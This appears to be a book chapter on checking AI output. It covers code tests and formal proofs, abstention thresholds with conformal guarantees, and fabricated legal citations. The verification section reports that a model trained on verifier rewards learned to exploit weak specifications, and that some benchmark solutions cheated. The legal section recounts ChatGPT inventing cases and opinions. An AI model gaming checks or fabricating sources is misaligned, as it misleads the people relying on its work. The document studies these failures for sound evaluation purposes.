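Sending reviewers only the answers that another checker has rejected saves time, but most of those rejections may be false alarms, as in the example of 670 rejects. People learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Kim, Rowell and colleagues had 50 pharmacists rate their trust in a pill-recognition system after every decision. When the system wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell further if it interrupted pharmacists after they had made a correct decision than if it showed its advice from the start. The difference was only about two points out of 100,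 but a reviewer who gets several such interruptions a day may soon start to dismiss them without looking.

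## Checking generated code with tests and proofs

Human reviewers get tired, but a computer can do much of the work of checking code by running the program and comparing its output with the right answer. For some programs, it can also check a proof that the output will be right for every input.

### What tests show

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A tester might try a leap-year function on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. If the function passes, it handles those four years correctly, but it could still fail on 2100 if the model wrote 1900 into the code as a special case.

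Testing a function on every input is practical only when it has few possible inputs. A computer can test a function on every year up to 9999 almost instantly. But a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years.

As with the dosing service, a large random sample of real inputs can put a limit on the error rate. But programmers usually choose test inputs by hand, so the rule of three doesn't apply to their tests. Even a good random sample gives little protection against attackers, who search for inputs that make the code fail. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security flaw in the Unix program Bash that went undiscovered for 25 years.

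Longer test suites find more faults. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 1,640 solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Of the 1,640 solutions, 1,519 passed the original tests but only 1,270 passed an extended set. At least 249 solutions, about one in six of those that passed the original tests, therefore failed the extended set.

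If the same model writes both the program and its tests, one misreading of the request can make both wrong in the same way. It is safer to take the expected results from the original requirement, or from someone who has not seen the code.

### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification is a precise description of what the program must do. It usually has a precondition, which specifies the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output.

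*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. The precondition is that n is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result s equals n(n + 1)/2. The program starts with i = 0 and s = 0. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds the new i to s.

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop has run. Here it is

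s = i(i + 1)/2

This is true at the start, when both sides are 0. If it is true before a pass through the loop, the pass adds i + 1 to s, and

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

which is the same statement for the next value of i. The loop stops when i reaches n, so s is then n(n + 1)/2. It must stop eventually, because each pass brings i one closer to n. These few lines cover infinitely many inputs, and nobody has to run the program.

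A proof checker then confirms each step. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, the author supplies invariants and other hints, and an automated solver fills in the routine logic. In Lean, the author writes out much more of the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks all of it. Lean usually takes more work, but *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas rechecking a Verus result requires Verus.

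### Why the author's error rate does not matter

Retrying until an answer passes is risky with an ordinary checker, which may accept a wrong answer, but a proof checker accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug. A model that writes 99 broken proofs for every valid one can therefore establish a result as firmly as a mathematician who never makes mistakes, though it takes longer.

This is true only if the model cannot change the statement or skip steps. Dafny and Lean both have commands that accept a fact without proof, which programmers use as placeholders. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore rejected any proof that altered the theorem or relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

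The clearest examples come from mathematics. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the search took 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day, sooner than anyone could have read it.

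According to Torres, the community checked four things: that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture, that the code compiles, that it proves the claimed theorem, and that no bug in the kernel let a false step through. Computers do most of the checking for the last three. The first needs human judgement, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also notes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community could compare the code with a statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but most new software has no trusted statement of this kind.

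A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a correct program may be hard to prove. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, had a model write four versions of a program for each of 73 tasks. After two rounds of repair, they could prove 154 of the 292 versions correct, including at least one version for 49 of the tasks. A developer whose proof fails can therefore ask for a differently structured program as well as another proof.

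### A verified program that returns 0

Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that is meant to return the largest number in a list but always returns 0. Its specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect, which should describe the right answer but only requires that the result not be negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7. The verifier still accepts it, with a valid proof, because 0 meets the incorrect specification.

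They distinguish three levels of checking, which the example passes or fails as follows.

| Level | Question | Result for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Does the verifier accept the proof? | Pass |
| Binding | Does the program's postcondition refer to something defined in a separate specification? | Pass: it names MaxCorrect |
| Fidelity | Does the specification capture what the user wanted? | Fail: it allows 0 |

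Many published evaluations report only the first level. To find out how much this leaves out, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and software translates it into Python. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a named specification. On two harder sets of problems, the verifier accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of samples, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those accepted had such a postcondition.

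Most of the accepted HumanEval programs (94.7%) had no postcondition. The verifier had proved, for example, that they would finish running, but not that they gave the right answers. The likely cause is the example in the system's prompt, which has no postcondition and includes test results that Dafny assumes instead of proving.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not by itself make a proof empty. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", can be a complete specification without referring to a named condition, and a program can refer to a named condition that is always true. The 1.9% therefore does not estimate how many programs had meaningful proofs. The 5.3% that had any postcondition is an upper limit on how many had a proof of what they return.

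In their own system, every verified program must pass the second level. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Weak specifications are one likely reason, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those also passed a check of the specification. So a correct program can have a faulty specification. The fault may do no harm at first, but if someone later changes the program and relies on the proof to catch mistakes, the new version may still pass verification with mistakes in it.

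### How often specifications are wrong

Even experts make errors in specifications. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 programming-contest problems, each with a specification that people had reviewed. They then turned most of the postconditions into small programs and ran these on wrong outputs, which a complete postcondition should reject. These tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a task to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for each if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

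Other groups report similar error rates in specifications. When Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny, they corrected 14 of the specifications (5.6%) after a language model reviewed them. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 10% of the specifications in an earlier benchmark, even though the benchmark's makers had tested them. Most of these problems are short and self-contained, and specifications for business software are probably harder to get right.

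Models can write specifications too, but a model that sees faulty code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both the requirement and an incorrect program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. When a specification wrongly let a program pass, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written a specification that was too weak. It therefore seems safer to have the model write the specification before it sees any code.

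Models rewarded for passing a verifier also find weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model by rewarding it for verified programs. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because it had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to errors the verifier reported, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

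A developer can test a specification by giving it right outputs that it must accept and wrong ones that it must reject. They can also look for contradictions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) let AI agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### Why benchmark scores differ so much

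Published success rates for verified code range from under 7% to 100%. The table includes *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), which tested models on proofs about 159 existing Rust programs.

| Study | What the model received | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Specification | Usually 5 | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Zhao and colleagues, AlgoVeri | Description and specification | 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, 7.8% in Lean |
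| Breen and colleagues, DafnyBench | Specification and program, without the proof hints | 20 | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues, contest problems | Description and specification | 20 | 56.4% |
| Xie and colleagues, VeriContest, proof only | Specification and program | 1 | 13.82% |
| Xie and colleagues, VeriContest, end to end | Description | 1 | 6.76% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, VeriContest, proof only | Description, specification and program | 40 | 100% |
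| Li and Wang | Specification and program | 100 tool calls | 73.0% |

Much of the variation comes from how much the model has to write. On DafnyBench, the model only restores missing hints to a finished program. On the end-to-end version of VeriContest, it starts from a description in English and must write a correct specification, program and proof. Given one attempt at each part separately, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program 97.51% of the time, a correct specification 57.16% and a valid proof 13.82%. Multiplying these gives 7.7%, close to the 6.76% it achieved on the end-to-end version.

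Results also depend on difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues' tasks include many simple functions, while AlgoVeri has 77 textbook algorithms, some of them hard to reason about. AlgoVeri uses equivalent specifications in all three languages, so its results also show the effect of the language. The model in the table, Gemini 3 Flash, did best in Dafny, where the solver does more of the proving. It scored 55.8% there before a second model removed solutions that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

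Allowing ten rounds of repair instead of one raised GPT-5.5's success at proofs from 14.5% to 48.5% on a sample of 200 VeriContest problems. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, had proved all 1,325 theorems from VeriContest's 1,007 problems in Lean, typically in about three minutes and for $1.20 each. On the original Verus task, it solved 18 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

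Larger programs are still difficult. The same model proved 89% of Li and Wang's smaller programs but only half of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. Ye and colleagues had agents write both code and proofs for 43 whole software projects with several connected parts, and the best agent completed 27.

As proofs get easier, specifications become the main limit on reliability. If GPT-5.5 could prove everything, the same multiplication would give an end-to-end success rate of about 56%, and nearly all the failures would come from wrong specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that writing specifications matters more as models get better at code and proofs. A newer model would probably write better specifications than GPT-5.5, but a proof checker cannot verify that they match what the user meant.

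### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, which can differ from what runs on the computer. The program that adds the numbers from 0 to n is correct in Dafny, where integers have no upper limit. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a direct translation that uses such integers fails once n reaches 65,536.

Li and Wang deliberately accept this gap for many of their programs. To make proofs easier, they replace most whole numbers of limited size with unlimited ones, and the rounded decimals that computers use with exact numbers. Their proofs show that the algorithm is right, but not that the running program never overflows or rounds badly. Serbanuta and colleagues keep the limits on whole numbers, so the proof fails if the program could overflow. They still depend on software that translates Rust into Lean. To check the translation,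 they ran 19,555 test cases through both versions, and the outputs always matched.

The compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, can also introduce errors, and so can the hardware. A verified program could still have divided wrongly on a faulty Pentium. A proof about one component doesn't cover the software around it, so verifying a dose calculator doesn't prevent extraction errors.

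A specification may also omit something users need, such as speed. Breen and colleagues ran 75 verified programs for easy contest problems under the contest's limits, and only 32 passed. Of the rest, 39 were too slow and four used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Developers should therefore run ordinary tests on the finished program even when they have a proof.

### When a proof is worth its cost

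Before models could write proofs, verification took too much work for most software. Tan reports that proofs were often three to ten times as long as the code, and that large projects took experts years. Developers mainly verified small, critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and software that controls access to data.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, developed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, and verified it with both proof and testing. Companies such as Cloudflare and MongoDB also use Cedar. AWS has a specification in Lean and tests whether the Rust program that customers use matches it. Access control justifies this effort because one mistake can expose private data, and attackers will look for inputs that ordinary tests miss.

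When a proof costs about a dollar, most of the remaining work is writing and reviewing the specification. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines, its specification 26 and its proof 94. A reviewer who trusts the checker can skip the proof but still has to read the specification, which is nearly as long as the program.

Proof is most useful when the specification is much simpler than the program. A fast sorting program can be intricate, but its specification needs only two conditions: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the same items as the input. For a program that calculates a weight-based dose, however, the specification is essentially the formula already in the program. A proof could still rule out overflow or a rounding fault, but it would not catch a wrong formula copied into both the specification and the program. For a program like that, a developer would probably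 gain more from checking the formula against its clinical source and testing every boundary.

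## Declining to answer when unsure

A proof can show that a dose calculator follows its formula, but not whether the weight on a smudged order is 12 kg or 17 kg. When the system can't tell, it can decline to answer and leave the order to a person. Every declined case makes work for someone, so the developer has to decide how sure the system must be before it answers.

### The answer-or-decline rule

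Suppose a wrong answer costs L, declining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering costs (1 − p)L on average. The system should answer only if this is less than c, which means

p > 1 − c/L

If having a pharmacist handle a declined case costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $20,000, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − 10/20,000, or 99.95%. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces this kind of rule to papers Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

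The formula assumes the pharmacist makes no mistakes. If pharmacists get a share h of declined cases wrong, declining costs c + hL, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/L − h. If h is 1 in 2,000, the threshold falls from 99.95% to 99.9%. Cases that a system declines are often hard for people too, so a hospital should measure h on those cases rather than on all orders.

The rule also requires the chance of being right for each case, not an average. In this example, an answer with a 99.9% chance of being right has an expected cost of $20, so the system should decline. At 99.99%, the expected cost is $2, so it should answer. The system therefore has to tell these two cases apart, and no published test seems to show that any model's confidence can do so. By the rule of three, such a test would need about 30,000 answers without an error to confirm that a model is right 99.99% of the time when it reports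 that confidence.

Researchers usually test much looser targets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested error targets from 5% to 30%, because the questions were too hard for its small models to do better. For stricter targets, a developer could instead measure the error rate on recognisable kinds of case, such as typed orders for adults with a recorded weight, and send all other cases to a person. This takes as many test cases but does not rely on the model's confidence.

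### Coverage and the trade-off curve

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers. A stricter cut-off lowers both coverage and errors. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 cases in which a system would get 50 wrong if it answered them all.

| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Wrong per case answered | Wrong per case received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
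| 99% | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 80% | 12 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 92% | 26 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| None (answers everything) | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases against coverage. Real systems fall between two extremes. If confidence ranked the cases perfectly, the system would decline all 50 wrong answers before any right one, and could answer 95% of cases without an error. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 5% however many cases the system declined.

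The last two columns of the table, the error rate per case received and the error rate per case answered, are easy to confuse. If a system answers only 10 of every 100 cases and gets five of those wrong, it gives a wrong answer in 5% of the cases it receives, but half of its answers are wrong. The total harm depends on the rate per case received, while a nurse looking at an answer needs to know the rate per case answered.

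### Where confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that these figures are often too high and that asking in a different way helps only sometimes. As noted earlier, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' figures were not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

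Software can also read the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is true. A right answer may get a low probability because the model could have phrased it in several ways. A wrong number may get a high one, especially if the model wrote out its working first. The final answer then mostly copies the result of the working, so its tokens can look almost certain even if an earlier step was wrong.

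Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this, groups answers by meaning and is zero when they all mean the same thing. Like voting, it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B had a semantic entropy of zero on many general-knowledge questions, including many that it got wrong. With Ministral 8B, neither token probabilities nor agreement could bring the error rate on biomedical questions below 15% unless the system declined to answer almost all of them.

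Agreement is also too coarse for very strict thresholds. If a developer draws 50 answers per question, every question on which all 50 agree gets the same top score, even though those answers may have very different chances of being right.

Developers can also train a separate program to predict whether an answer is right. Phillips and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity as it read each question. They compared it with semantic entropy by measuring how often each method gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

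| Model | Semantic entropy | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75% | 75% |
| Ministral 8B | 82% | 75% |

Neither method was best for every model. Combining the classifier with a measure such as semantic entropy usually improved results, though less reliably on the hardest medical questions. The classifier needs labelled training examples.

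Terven and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. On one set of trivia questions, filtering answers with the trained judge instead of the original model's own judgement raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. A better source of confidence can therefore improve both coverage and accuracy. But on a different set of questions, without retraining, the trained judge scored worse than a system that always declined.

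### Why models guess

A model might decline too rarely because it can't tell when it is wrong, or because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many other facts the text leaves out.

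Later training could teach the model to decline, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, declining never beats guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who use scores on such tests to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses more.

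Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

They propose that each test question include the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The 99.95% threshold in the pharmacy example would need a penalty of 1,999.

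They then tested four leading models from 2025 with these penalties. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had always declined. At a penalty of 9, a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right.

The researchers also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

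| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer would adopt it only if the score included the penalty, not if they looked at accuracy alone. Newer models may decline more appropriately, and SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so these scores are weak evidence of how models would handle questions about doses or tax bills. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people who use a model rarely state a penalty.

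Penalties for wrong answers encourage a model to decline, but it still has to learn which of its answers are doubtful. Terven and colleagues tried to teach this to Qwen3-14B by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. None of the reward or training schedule changes they tested produced a consistent gain, although each of their 12 training runs used only 504 questions.

Jiang proved that, for questions with two possible answers, the benefit of learning to decline also depends on the pattern a system has to learn. If the pattern is a rule with one boundary, such as a minimum age, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the penalty for an error. Once the system has seen enough examples, the benefit for a rule with two boundaries, such as a safe range, stays below a fixed limit however large the penalty is. These are worst-case results about ideal learners, so they don't predict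 how well a particular language model will do.

### Choosing a cut-off from test results

A developer does not need to take a model's confidence at face value. Conformal methods use labelled test cases to choose a cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that controls the error rate among answered cases. It works as follows:

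1. Choose the target error rate α, the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is wrong, and a list of K possible cut-offs.
2. Run the system on held-out cases (cases that nobody used to build it). Record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
3. For each cut-off, count the answers the system would have given and how many were wrong.
4. From those counts, compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate, allowing each limit a chance of δ/K of being too low.
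5. Choose the loosest cut-off whose limit is no higher than α. If there is none, the system can't meet the target with this source of confidence.

Dividing δ by K matters because each cut-off is another chance for a bad system to appear reliable by chance. The paper's algorithm omits this division, so a developer should follow the paper's equation instead.

Suppose the target is 3% and δ is 5% in the invented test of 1,000 cases. With four cut-offs, each limit has a 1.25% chance of being too low.

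| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| None | 5.0% | 6.8% |

The developer should choose the 95% cut-off. The 80% cut-off also had an observed error rate below 3%, but its true error rate could easily be above 3%.

Strict targets need many more cases. For a target of 0.1% with 20 possible cut-offs, the system must answer about 6,000 cases without an error, twice as many as for one cut-off fixed in advance. These figures use the exact Clopper–Pearson formula for the limit. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is adequate for a target of 10% but impractical for 0.1%, where it would need about three million error-free cases.

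Another common method controls wrong answers per case received. It chooses the loosest cut-off at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of test cases, including those the system declines, and k the number it answers wrongly. For a target of 0.1%, 999 cases without a wrong answer are enough. It needs fewer cases partly because its guarantee is weaker. The error rate meets the target on average over many possible sets of test cases, but a developer who happens to draw an unusually easy set may get a cut-off that is too loose.

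Researchers use the name "conformal risk control" for both kinds of guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limit on errors as a share of all cases received, while *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limit on errors as a share of cases answered. A buyer offered a "10% guarantee" should ask whether it means 10% of cases received or 10% of cases answered.

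### The minimum share declined

If a model is wrong too often, no choice of cut-off can avoid declining a certain share of cases. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, α the target among answered cases, and d the share declined. At best, every declined case is one the system would have got wrong. The remaining errors are then μ − d, out of 1 − d answered cases, so the system meets its target only if

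(μ − d) / (1 − d) ≤ α

Rearranging this gives

d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A system with a base error rate of 5% must decline at least 4.9% of cases to reach a target of 0.1% on the cases it answers. To decline that few when 500 of 10,000 answers would be wrong, it would have to decline 491 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

A real system also declines many right answers. If only one in five declined cases would have been wrong, the system has to decline about 25% of cases to reach the same target, which is five times the minimum. The formula is therefore most useful for ruling out a plan early. If a hospital's pharmacists can handle only 3% of orders by hand, a model with a 5% error rate cannot meet the target, and the developer has to improve the model.

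*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this formula to existing models. On a standard test of finding names in news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of cases to reach a 10% error rate. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42% and would have to decline at least 35.6%. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%, the best of three methods could guarantee the target in only 80.

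### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another where the model's base error rate was above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the cut-off gradually as errors appeared did not help, but a monitor that was given the right answer to every case afterwards correctly withheld approval in all 16.

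Salem and colleagues found that a single cut-off missed the target in up to 47% of trials when they moderately changed the proportions of different groups of questions. They then set a separate cut-off for each group and subgroup. On one set of school science questions, two of their three models met the target in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of these two models declined every question and the other still missed the target in its worst group.

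The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If the test marks wrong answers as right, the procedure will choose a cut-off that lets similar wrong answers through. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on 508 questions whose answers were database queries. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and the system ran them and grouped those that returned the same result. It answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence. The researchers set the cut-off to allow wrong answers on at most 10% of questions received.

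The system met this target almost exactly when scored by the usual automatic check. Two database experts then reviewed every distinct answer from two of the models, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged that the system had answered 20.0% of questions wrongly with one model and 17.2% with the other. These percentages count all questions, including those the system declined, so the error rate among the answers it gave was higher.

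One cause was that the automatic check was too lenient. It ran the model's query and a reference query on a single database and accepted the answer if the results matched, but two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. For example, a query for students who own both a cat and a dog might compare only first names. It gives the right result unless the database has one Anna who owns a cat and a different Anna who owns a dog.

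Some reference queries were also wrong. One searched for "timmothy" in a database that stored the name as "Timmothy", so it found nothing, while the model's query found the student's phone number. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions had a faulty reference query.

A stricter automatic check required the two queries to agree on dozens of databases, but the experts still judged 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong. They also judged that most of the answers it rejected were not wrong. A developer therefore needs experts to recheck the labels, as in the dosing test, before using them to set a cut-off.

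### A limit on systems that never err

A system that could decline whenever it was unsure might seem able to avoid errors altogether and still do everything a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that this is impossible under strict definitions of three properties:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline.
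- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. The proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's results about the limits of mathematics and computing. For a system that judges whether programs always finish running, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, whose input is another program P and a step-by-step record of the system judging P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always finishes, G runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

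If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that the system has correctly approved. But the system can never approve G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that approval, and G would have to return a result different from the one it returns, which is impossible. So people who trust the system can prove that G always finishes, but the system has to decline.

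The proof relies on people being entitled to assume that the system is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, their proof about G fails too. Retraining the system to recognise G does not remove the limit, because the same method produces a new program that the retrained system can't judge. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through a network. They also extend the result to systems that give probabilities accurate to within 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes running, there is a program that finishes at least 99% of the time but that the system always declines to judge.

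These worst-case results concern problems that refer to the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. The theorem rules out a flawless system that matches people on every possible problem, but not a dosing service that meets a target of 1 in 2,000 on ordinary medicine orders.

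## Legal citations

A citation in a legal brief shows the judge which earlier decision supports an argument and where to find it. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that the decision exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument.

### Four claims in one citation

Suppose a brief argues that states may not segregate public schools. It cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, and quotes the sentence "Separate educational facilities are inherently unequal." The lawyer who signs the brief is making four claims.

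| Claim | In the example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A court decided a case called *Brown v. Board of Education* | Search a database of decisions |
| The reference is right | The case begins at page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports* | Look up the reference and compare the name |
| The quotation is in it | The opinion contains those exact words | Search the text of the opinion |
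| It supports the point and is still good law | The court ruled against segregated public schools, and no later decision has overturned it | Read the opinion and later decisions about it |

A database that contains the decision can settle every row except the last. The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free collection of US court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the project's software can compare all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million on record and flag any it can't find. A flagged case may still be real, because no collection is complete. The lookup could also find the wrong case if a model swaps two digits and writes 347 U.S. 438, so the name has to match too.

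A search for a quotation has to allow for omitted words and for errors in scanned text. It should also show where in the opinion the words appear, because a sentence from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected, is not what the court decided.

Someone has to read the opinion to see whether it supports the point it is cited for. Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks later decisions and flags cases that courts have overturned or weakened. The established citators require paid subscriptions, and Free Law Project is testing a free one. A lawyer still has to read the later decision, because a court can reject one part of an earlier ruling and leave the rest in force.

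### From one case in 2023 to 2,334

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had made those up too. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the error.

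These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. A case normally qualifies only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

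The number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

That may be right, but nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of cases without knowing how many filings were written with AI, and nobody knows that. The 2,334 bad filings would be about 0.2% of a million but about 2% of 100,000. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but did not write about. It could therefore fall because lawyers make fewer mistakes or because judges no longer think the mistakes are worth mentioning.

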